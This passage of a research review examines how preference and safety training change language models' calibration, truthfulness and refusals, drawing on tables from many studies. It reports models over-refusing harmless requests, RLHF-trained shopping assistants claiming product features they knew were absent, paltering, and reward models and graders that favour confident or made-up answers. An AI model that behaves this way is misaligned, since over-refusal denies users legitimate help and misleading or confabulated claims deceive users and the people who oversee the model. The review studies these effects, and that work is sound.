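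These findings conflict less with Nakkiran and colleagues' results than they seem to. The theory predicts calibration after SFT only on questions similar to the training data, and only if the model has not overfitted, meaning it has not learned the examples too closely to do well on new text. Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small dataset and tested on different material, and the effects they found of repetition, uniform data and LoRA all point to overfitting. They also measured the probability of a single token, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between whole answers.

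Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model already trained on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to calibration. This may not be true of RLHF in general. Their use of LoRA, which limits how much a model can change, could explain the result, as could starting with a model that SFT had already made less calibrated. Neither group tested both recipes on one base model with both measures, so these explanations remain untested.

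### How much a temperature adjustment can repair

Xiao and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They describe three as trained with DPO and one as trained with RLHF. Calibration error, measured only on each model's favoured option, ranged from 14.2% to 20.1%. Fitting a temperature to each model lowered the error to between 6.0% and 11.3%, a reduction of roughly half in each case.

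A temperature fitted to one set of questions did not always work on another. On a separate set of science questions, the adjustment reduced the error of Olmo 2 7B only from 13.3% to 11.6%. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this unevenness by predicting a separate temperature for each token. This method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Preference training therefore does not always change a model's confidence as uniformly as Kadavath and colleagues' result suggested.

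Calibration can also recover with more training. When Xiao and colleagues gave their four models further supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%, and accuracy rose slightly.

Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because their calibration was notably poor, and passed over Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Their results therefore show how bad miscalibration can get and how far it can be reversed, but are little evidence of how common it is.

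### Why reasoning complicates the comparison

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which can worsen calibration even without preference training. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models were well calibrated when they answered mathematics questions immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first.

Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, so the model's confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on nearly every problem of this kind, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is underconfident by about 40 percentage points. Reasoning has made the most common answer very reliable, but individual attempts still go wrong.

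Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory's explanation, that a model cannot tell in advance which answer its reasoning will reach. They trained small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's final answers from the question alone, using five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. Calibration tended to be worse where prediction was harder, and most of the difficult cases involved reasoning.

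Comparing a base model that answers directly with a post-trained model that reasons would therefore mix the effect of post-training with the effect of reasoning. For a fair comparison, both models should answer in the same style. Even then, the final answer may not show where miscalibration arises. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend measuring calibration throughout the reasoning, since an overconfident mistake in an early step can carry through to the end.

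### The forced-choice objection

The GPT-4 plot led to an internet forum debate about whether poorer calibration has anything to do with honesty. Suppose a model considers A 80% likely to be right and B 20% likely. A helpful assistant should always answer A, or better still "probably A", rather than answer B one time in five. But its probability of saying A is then 100%, so a calibration plot will show it as overconfident by 20 percentage points. The model has not misreported its beliefs, because nobody asked how sure it was.

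On this view, a base model's probability of writing A can also serve as its estimate of how likely A is to be correct. After preference training teaches the model to give the best reply, this probability measures how consistently it chooses A.

Newer data partly support the objection. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. The last column below gives the error each post-trained model would have if it always assigned 100% probability to its favoured option.

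| Model | Error, base | Error, post-trained | Accuracy, post-trained | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 69% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 83% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 74% | 0.26 |

The Gemma models behave almost exactly as the objection predicts, and the Qwen models come close. The Llama models do not fit the prediction. Their errors are about half the figure in the last column, so they still spread their probability across the options, but not widely enough. A participant in the forum debate raised a similar point about GPT-4, whose probabilities between 10% and 40% were much better calibrated than those between 60% and 90%. A habit of always choosing the most likely answer would not explain that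 pattern.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also checked whether the chat format caused the increase in error. Post-trained models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, while base models do not. Without those markers, the post-trained models' average error was still 13.1 percentage points higher than the base models'. Adding the markers raised it by another 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the training.

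The objection does show that high token probabilities or strong agreement are not, by themselves, evidence of dishonesty. A better test is to ask the model how sure it is.

### Asking models how sure they are

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, put this question to ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. They compared each model's stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence was often better calibrated, especially when the model had to suggest several answers and give a probability for each. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4:

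| Measure of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ (science questions) | *TruthfulQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

These results support the forced-choice objection, because GPT-4 could describe uncertainty that its choice of answers did not show. But even the best of these three methods had an error of nearly 20 percentage points on *TruthfulQA*.

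Lower calibration error did not always make the confidence more useful. On TriviaQA, asking Claude 1 for its confidence reduced the error from 0.074 to 0.049, but stated confidence was worse than agreement for identifying which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues measured this by tracking accuracy as a model answers more of the questions, starting with those where it is most confident. On this measure, where higher is better, Claude 1 scored 0.839 with stated confidence and 0.915 with agreement.

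Tian and colleagues also did not ask the base models for their confidence. Their only before-and-after comparison used the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and RLHF generally made those less calibrated. The study shows that a post-trained model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its answers, but not whether training made that stated confidence better or worse calibrated.

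Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made that comparison with their six models. They proposed each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be right. Post-training increased the error for every model with all three methods they used.

| Method | Average error, base | Average error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying "true" when asked if the option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
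| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The forced-choice objection can explain the first row, where the model had to choose between "true" and "false", but not easily the other two, where the model was free to express doubt.

But the stated percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always replied "25%" would have a calibration error of zero while telling the user nothing. The Brier score helps to detect this by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always replying "25%" scores 0.1875. Only one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, beat that figure, scoring 0.14 before post-training and 0.25 after. For the other five, both versions did worse than the constant reply. So the clearest evidence that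 post-training made useful confidence estimates worse comes from one model out of six.

The same researchers showed post-trained models identical answers, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. An honest report should not depend on who gave the answer, so stated confidence does not directly measure what the model believes. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

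Reward models may encourage this confident tone. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident replies, whether or not they are correct. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The same paper found that even at a high temperature, language models were more likely to use emphatic wording than hedged wording. A temperature adjustment can therefore correct a model's probabilities without making it express more doubt to the user.

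### The missing test of harmlessness training

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of harmlessness or refusal data. The RLHF model in Kadavath and colleagues' test was trained to be helpful and harmless at the same time. For GPT-4, OpenAI added safety-related prompts to RLHF and used automated graders to reward refusals of harmful requests and answers to safe ones. Calibration got worse in both cases, but we can't tell from these results which part of the training was responsible.

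Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that training can worsen calibration even when the data isn't specifically about safety, since Alpaca and OpenAssistant are general collections of instructions and replies. Harmlessness training could still add to the damage, reduce it or make no difference.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide the most direct effect of refusal training, a growing tendency to avoid the question. Xiao and colleagues, for example, divide the probability of each letter by the total probability of all four letters. If a model gives A 30%, the other three letters 10% between them, and a refusal 60%, they would calculate its confidence in A as 75%, the same as for a model that never refuses and gives A 75%. Such a test can still detect changes in how a model ranks the answers.

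These studies mostly used trivia, science, mathematics and exam questions, which give a model little reason to refuse. If refusal training affects honesty mainly on sensitive subjects, these studies would probably miss the effect.

Developers have the base models and training data needed to test harmlessness training on its own, but they rarely publish even basic calibration results. The 2026 review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results for nine recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, although the public reports for all nine covered dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. The reviewers describe their check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They also note that measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a judgment of whether each answer is correct, and that most current benchmarks already provide both.

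## Truthfulness measured before and after preference training

Calibration concerns how sure a model is, and a badly calibrated model can still give true answers. Researchers test whether preference training makes models say more false things by asking the same factual questions before and after it. Two such comparisons used the same human preference dataset and got opposite results.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built the collection. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the one to avoid. According to *Beyond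 the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the data, developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

### A fall in small models

Li and colleagues used about 100,000 of these comparisons to train three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies (SFT), then applied either RLHF or DPO. They tested the models on a multiple-choice form of *TruthfulQA*, which has 817 questions. Each question came with four or five possible answers, and the model had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, mostly during SFT.

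The 25% appears to be a share of the original accuracy, not a fall of 25 percentage points. The same paper gives a 31% improvement on a test of recognising immoral actions, where the average error rate went from 56.8% to about 39%. That is a drop of 17.5 points, or 31% of the starting rate. An earlier version of the paper, which tested only Pythia models, includes the truthfulness scores themselves:

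| Model | Before training | After SFT | After RLHF | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

The largest model scores 36% lower after RLHF and 20% lower after DPO than at the start, but the average fall is only about 11 percentage points.

Random guessing would score about 20%. The largest model scored not far above that before RLHF and close to it afterward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model ended well below it. A model can score below chance if it tends to pick the wrong answers in *TruthfulQA*, which are popular misconceptions.

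A model also scores badly if it doesn't repeat any of the options. Li and colleagues dropped models smaller than 1.4 billion parameters from the later version because those models could not keep to the answer format. The four remaining models followed it on 92% to 100% of questions before training. If training made the models wordier, that share could fall and lower the score, even if the models' knowledge stayed the same. One sample reply in the paper is hard to interpret because it starts with the number of the true option and continues with the text of a false one.

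### Which part of the data was responsible?

Li and colleagues describe their data as a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness examples, so the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which kind caused it. The data may have contained few harmlessness examples. Bai and colleagues count about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in the part of the collection gathered before its final round. Li and colleagues used 100,000 examples, which is close to the helpfulness count and well below the total of 140,000. If they used only the helpfulness part, their result is not evidence about harmlessness training.

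Another of their tests points to helpfulness. They asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about groups of people. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, again mostly during SFT. In the earlier version, the two largest models preferred "yes" to "no" for every statement after RLHF. Training that penalised unkind statements about groups should have had the opposite effect.

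Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness examples made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts. A tendency to say yes might also explain the improvement on the ethics test. The test asked only whether immoral actions were wrong, so the right answer was always yes.

Li and colleagues used influence functions to trace the changes to particular training examples. These functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its loss on a test example would change if one training example were given more weight. The researchers collected the model's answers before and after each stage of training, then scored every training example from −1 to 1 by how far it pushed the model towards the later answers.

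For Pythia 6.9B, the average score for the change in truthfulness during SFT was 0.021, compared with 0.064 for the change in agreement with stereotypes. Li and colleagues interpret a low average as a sign that a few examples caused most of the change. Removing those examples might therefore prevent much of the harm.

They also hand-picked some examples that looked harmful and checked their scores. In one, a user asks which candy sells best in the United States, and neither of the two replies names a candy. Whichever reply the crowdworker preferred, training on that choice with SFT or RLHF would teach the model to avoid answering a harmless factual question.

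The published averages are broken down by training stage and benchmark, but not by type of example. Adding up the same scores separately for helpfulness and harmlessness examples would take little extra work and give a first estimate of which type did more damage.

### A rise in large models

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on helpfulness and harmlessness data together. RLHF improved the large models' accuracy on *TruthfulQA*, and the improvement grew with size.

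Their results on seven general tests followed a similar pattern. When the models answered without worked examples, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of small models and raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The exception was TriviaQA, a factual recall test where even the large models did not improve.

Size could explain why the two studies disagree, since Li and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters. But the studies also differed in other ways:

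| | Li and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Training before RLHF | Imitating preferred replies | Imitating a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless |
| How the model answers *TruthfulQA* | Repeats one of the options | Gives one option the highest probability |
| Change in accuracy | Fell | Rose in large models |

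The training before RLHF may matter most, because most of the loss in truthfulness in Li and colleagues' models occurred there. A preferred reply only has to be better than the alternative, so it can still contain mistakes, and SFT teaches the model to copy the whole reply. Li and colleagues give this explanation for a slight rise in toxic language after SFT, and it could also apply to false statements. Bai and colleagues skipped SFT. Their models started from training based on a prompt that described an assistant who avoids false information and admits uncertainty, and this training may have contributed to the gain in truthfulness.

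The scoring method also matters. Comparing the probabilities of the listed answers always produces a choice, so a model cannot lose points for failing to follow the format.

Bai and colleagues offer another explanation for the improvement. They had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. They also sent some experienced workers suggestions for the harmlessness task, including asking for important information and treating factual errors as harmful. Some of the harmlessness data may therefore have penalised falsehoods directly.

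The crowdworkers could reward honesty only when they recognised it. Bai and colleagues did not expect the workers to check many facts, and found that the workers often preferred replies with links that did not work. The researchers concluded that human feedback was probably not the best way to train honesty.

The reward models had a similar weakness. On a separate set of paired replies, the best one chose the better reply 86% of the time. In its three most confident errors, the better reply admitted ignorance and the other gave a polished but misleading answer. When asked how US presidential elections work, for example, the assistant in the better reply said it did not know and suggested a web search. The other reply described the Electoral College with several errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538), and the reward model scored it much higher. Neither reply contained anything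 harmful. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so they were unlike the ones the reward model had learned from. Still, a language model trained against such a score would learn to give misleading answers instead of admitting ignorance.

Anthropic also had models that could have shown the effect of the harmlessness data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) says the company trained some models only on helpfulness data and others on both kinds. Bai and colleagues compare the two groups on helpfulness and harmlessness, but they discuss *TruthfulQA* only for models trained on both. The improvement is therefore a counterexample to the claim that harmlessness data always makes a model less truthful, but it does not show whether those models would have been more truthful without that data.

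Their experiments with reward models suggest why small models might be worse affected. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did equally badly on helpfulness. A reward model trained on both has to apply the right standard to each request, and larger ones were better at this. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest. A small reward model might therefore apply the harmlessness standard to ordinary questions and reward evasive answers to them, although nobody has tested whether this happened on *TruthfulQA*.

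### When the reward is a satisfied customer

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied preference training that had no harmlessness goal. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth.

In their main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant can see the products' specifications. The researchers created 3,600 scenarios by varying whether the cheapest product's specifications showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or gave no information about it. Another language model then judged the assistant's claims.

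Liang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the assistant could see | Claimed the feature was present | Said it was unknown | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
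| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the specifications did not mention the feature, most of the model's responses stated this before training, but fewer than one in ten did afterwards. When the product lacked the feature, two-thirds of the trained model's responses still told the customer that the product had it. Llama-2-7b changed similarly.

The researchers also wanted to know whether RLHF had changed what the models believed. They asked about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and used the probability of the model's first token as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

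BI = 1 − | r |

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it claims the statement is true. Suppose a model thinks five products each have a 90% chance of having a feature and five others each have a 10% chance. If it claims the feature only for the first five, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the others, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always stated the opposite of its belief would have an r of −1 and also score 0, so the sign of r has to be checked separately.

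RLHF raised the index by 0.285. It also weakened the association between the specifications and the model's claims, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

This measure of belief is a token probability and depends on the wording of the question. But when the feature was absent, the assistant had just read text containing the correct information. The false claims in those cases are therefore stronger evidence of dishonesty than a wrong answer on *TruthfulQA*, which may only reflect a misconception.

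After RLHF, paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, became 57.8% more common. For example, one trained model, asked to find a vacuum cleaner, made a true statement about a product but left out a crucial fact. A test that only checks each statement against the facts would miss this. Paltering also became more harmful, with its estimated effect on how well customers' purchases served them going from −0.49 to −0.89, the largest harm of the four kinds of misleading language the researchers studied. The four kinds also became more common in a broader set of advice scenarios and, by smaller amounts, on political questions.

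The share of replies with a top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The training rewarded models for how satisfied customers were immediately after the conversation, before they could find out whether the product would disappoint them. It did not penalize harmful content or reward refusals. The same pressure produces sycophancy, and it was enough to make models with 7 to 8 billion parameters misstate facts they had been given.

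Preference training can also make models more truthful if it rewards accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) modifies DPO to favour factual answers. One step swaps the labels on two answers when the preferred one is less factual. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, adding the swap to the modified DPO reduced the rate of hallucinations (invented facts) from 3.2% to 0.8%. Standard DPO with the same swap had a rate of 3.6%. The method did not make the answers less helpful.

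### Adding safety data alone

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, came closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They started with models that had already learned to reason at length and gave them further supervised training on only safety examples.

Huang and colleagues used two training sets of 1,000 examples and went through each five times. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question comes with the same short piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds. They measured accuracy on competition and other mathematics problems and on graduate-level science questions. They also asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and recorded how often it gave a harmful answer.

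| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The safety data caused the change in this experiment, because the researchers added nothing else, but it is less clear which property of the data was responsible. DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse and to reason briefly in a fixed form. After this training, the model's average accuracy was lower than that of the version that had never learned to reason at length, as if it had lost that ability and more. To separate the effect of refusal from that of brief reasoning, Huang and colleagues would have needed a third dataset of 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning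 and ordinary answers.

Results for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the style of the examples matters. On the science questions, DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points, while SafeChain lowered it by only 1.0. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar text does less damage. Brevity may not be the main problem, because a study cited in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

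Even a clean result would concern ability more than honesty, because a model that gets a competition problem wrong has usually failed to solve it. Later work also measures ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes writing code and understanding conversations, and describes earlier findings that RLHF lowered scores on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. None of these measures can distinguish a model that has lost an answer from one that conceals it.

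Refusals can also lower a model's score on a test that counts only correct answers, even when everything the model does say is true. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses *TruthfulQA* differently, as a set of harmless questions that a model has no reason to refuse. It attributes the refusals that do occur to RLHF, which it says can push harmlessness too far and make answers overly cautious.

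Huang and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to tell whether a model has become less able to answer or is deliberately avoiding the answer. They asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f". Before safety training, their model found the word after long reasoning. After training on SafeChain, it still did not refuse, but it no longer gave the right word. They suggest that its reasoning had got worse. The model did offer other vulgar words, which makes deliberate avoidance less likely, but a single wrong answer cannot rule it out. Asking the trained model to choose the word from a list, or measuring the probability it gives the word, would help show whether it still knew the answer. Doing the same with a large set of sensitive factual questions would make the experiment a test of honesty.

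## Over-refusal studies and the reasons models give for refusing

The comparisons so far score models' answers. Refusal training first affects whether a model answers at all, and a refusal can contain a true or false statement, such as "I don't know". Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests and, less frequently, what reasons the models give for refusing.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

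Two benchmarks established the approach used in over-refusal studies. XSTest, from 2023, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts of similar structure. OR-Bench, from 2024, contains harmless prompts that resemble unsafe instructions. A typical harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both benchmarks and two others on 21 models whose weights are public. Language models acting as judges labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

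| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both measures. Safer models therefore do not necessarily over-refuse more. The rates varied less within model families than between them, which Al Hasan and Biswas take as a sign that the rates depend more on post-training than on architecture. The table shows how widely the rates can differ, but it includes no current frontier models, so it does not measure how often the newest systems over-refuse.

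The refusal rate also depends on the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When one user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to give a reply that might seem discriminatory. The average over all subjects can be low even when the refusal rate is high on sensitive ones, where questions about honesty are most likely.

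A benchmark must also define in advance which requests are harmless. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help in evading rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. These requests involve real rule-breaking, so refusing them is not the kind of classification mistake that over-refusal benchmarks measure. According to the paper, the model fails because it does not judge whether the rule deserves to be obeyed.

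### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Most of the words in the harmful requests used for refusal training are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but training raises the probability of refusal given the whole request, and nothing in the example marks "fake" as the reason. The harmless phrases can therefore become what the paper calls refusal triggers.

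To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. A request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then rewrote these harmless requests in three steps, making them less similar to the originals each time. The table gives the refusal rates of an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything before training.

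| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Refusals weighted 20%, ordinary answers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim left | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals fell as the requests became less similar to the training examples, but when training included ordinary answers, even the least similar version was refused nearly half the time.

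Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an account of why the effect travels. When a model trains on a refusal of prompt x, the probability that it refuses a different prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's responses to two prompts depend on its parameters. When K is high, an adjustment that makes the model refuse one prompt also makes it refuse the other. Lu and colleagues estimated K for small sets of toxic, seemingly toxic and ordinary prompts. K between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high from the start of training to the end, so the model learned to refuse without learning to tell the two kinds apart.

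Only about 5% of the training mix was refusals (1,000, alongside 20,000 ordinary examples), close to the share of safety prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The three models trained on it still came to refuse more than 20% of seemingly toxic prompts. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training.

The wording of the training replies also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. Most safety examples open with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain the danger. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on replies of this form. The figure rose to 60% when the stock sentence was moved to the end, 71% when it was removed, and 80% when the explanation also named the specific act that was wrong.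 These gains came with a small rise in compliance with one set of harmful requests, from 2% to between 5% and 6%. A stock sentence fits every harmful request equally well, so training on it does little to teach the model what makes a particular request harmful.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, ran the experiment with the clearest control. They collected "jailbreaks", harmful requests disguised by role-play or hypothetical framing, and had two Llama models each answer every one 64 times. For each model, they kept the jailbreaks that succeeded sometimes but not always, and trained it on the hardest half, with one of its own harmless replies as the target. They trained one comparison version on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, and another on the jailbreaks alternated with harmless requests in the same role-play style.

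| Training | 8B: harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | 8B: successful jailbreaks | 3B: harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | 3B: successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 11.5% | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary prompts | 32.4% | 12.8% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 83.8% | 2.1% | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 49.0% | 5.1% | 66.2% | 3.4% |

Training without harmless examples raised refusals of harmless lookalikes from 14–22% to 74–94%, while mixing in harmless examples limited the rise to 30–72%. These ranges include results from a second test set and from versions trained on a random half of the jailbreaks. Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55% without the harmless examples and to 14–19% with them.

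The version trained on ordinary prompts changed far less, so the safety examples caused most of the increase. This is rare evidence about the effect of safety data alone, but it does not separate refusal data from other harmlessness data, because Gupta and colleagues selected target replies for being harmless, and not all harmless replies are refusals. They measured only whether the models refused, not whether the remaining answers were true.

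Mixing harmless examples into refusal training reduces over-refusal most when they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. With the ordinary instructions, the uncensored Llama model refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 0.99%. However, the matched examples gave somewhat weaker protection against harmful requests. Attacks from one benchmark succeeded 7.95% of the time, compared with 1.36% with the ordinary instructions.

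### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed what it rewarded models for in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the weakness of OpenAI's earlier method, which taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The researchers asked o3, a model trained that way, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge. It gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

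The new method judges the reply instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion (general guidance without dangerous detail) and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores helpfulness, h, and another scores safety, s, each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Helpfulness can be indirect, so useful alternatives and a transparent, well-reasoned refusal both raise h. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works:

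| Reply to a dangerous request | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An open refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Made-up instructions that would not work, if the grader believes them useful | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The formula makes a bare refusal a poor choice, which should reduce over-refusal and encourage the model to explain itself. But the last row shows the evasive confabulation that theory predicts when a grader cannot check facts. Whether the model is rewarded for this depends on the helpfulness grader, because neither score measures truth directly.

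OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues scored both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful than the other version's on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, where a bare refusal scores 1. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%.

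Most of the gain thus came from better replies to requests that the model should not fully answer. But the new method gives some legitimate users less information. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the figures that o3 had supplied for the pyrotechnic question, though a licensed technician might well need them. It listed what it would not provide and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A partial answer that left out the same figures without saying so could mislead the user more than a refusal would. Yuan and colleagues graded safety, helpfulness and severity of harm, so their results do not establish how often safe completions disclose what they leave out.

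### Does over-refusal make a model dishonest?

An open refusal withholds an answer but makes no false claim about the subject. It can still make a model look less honest, because researchers usually compute accuracy and calibration only on the questions the model answers.

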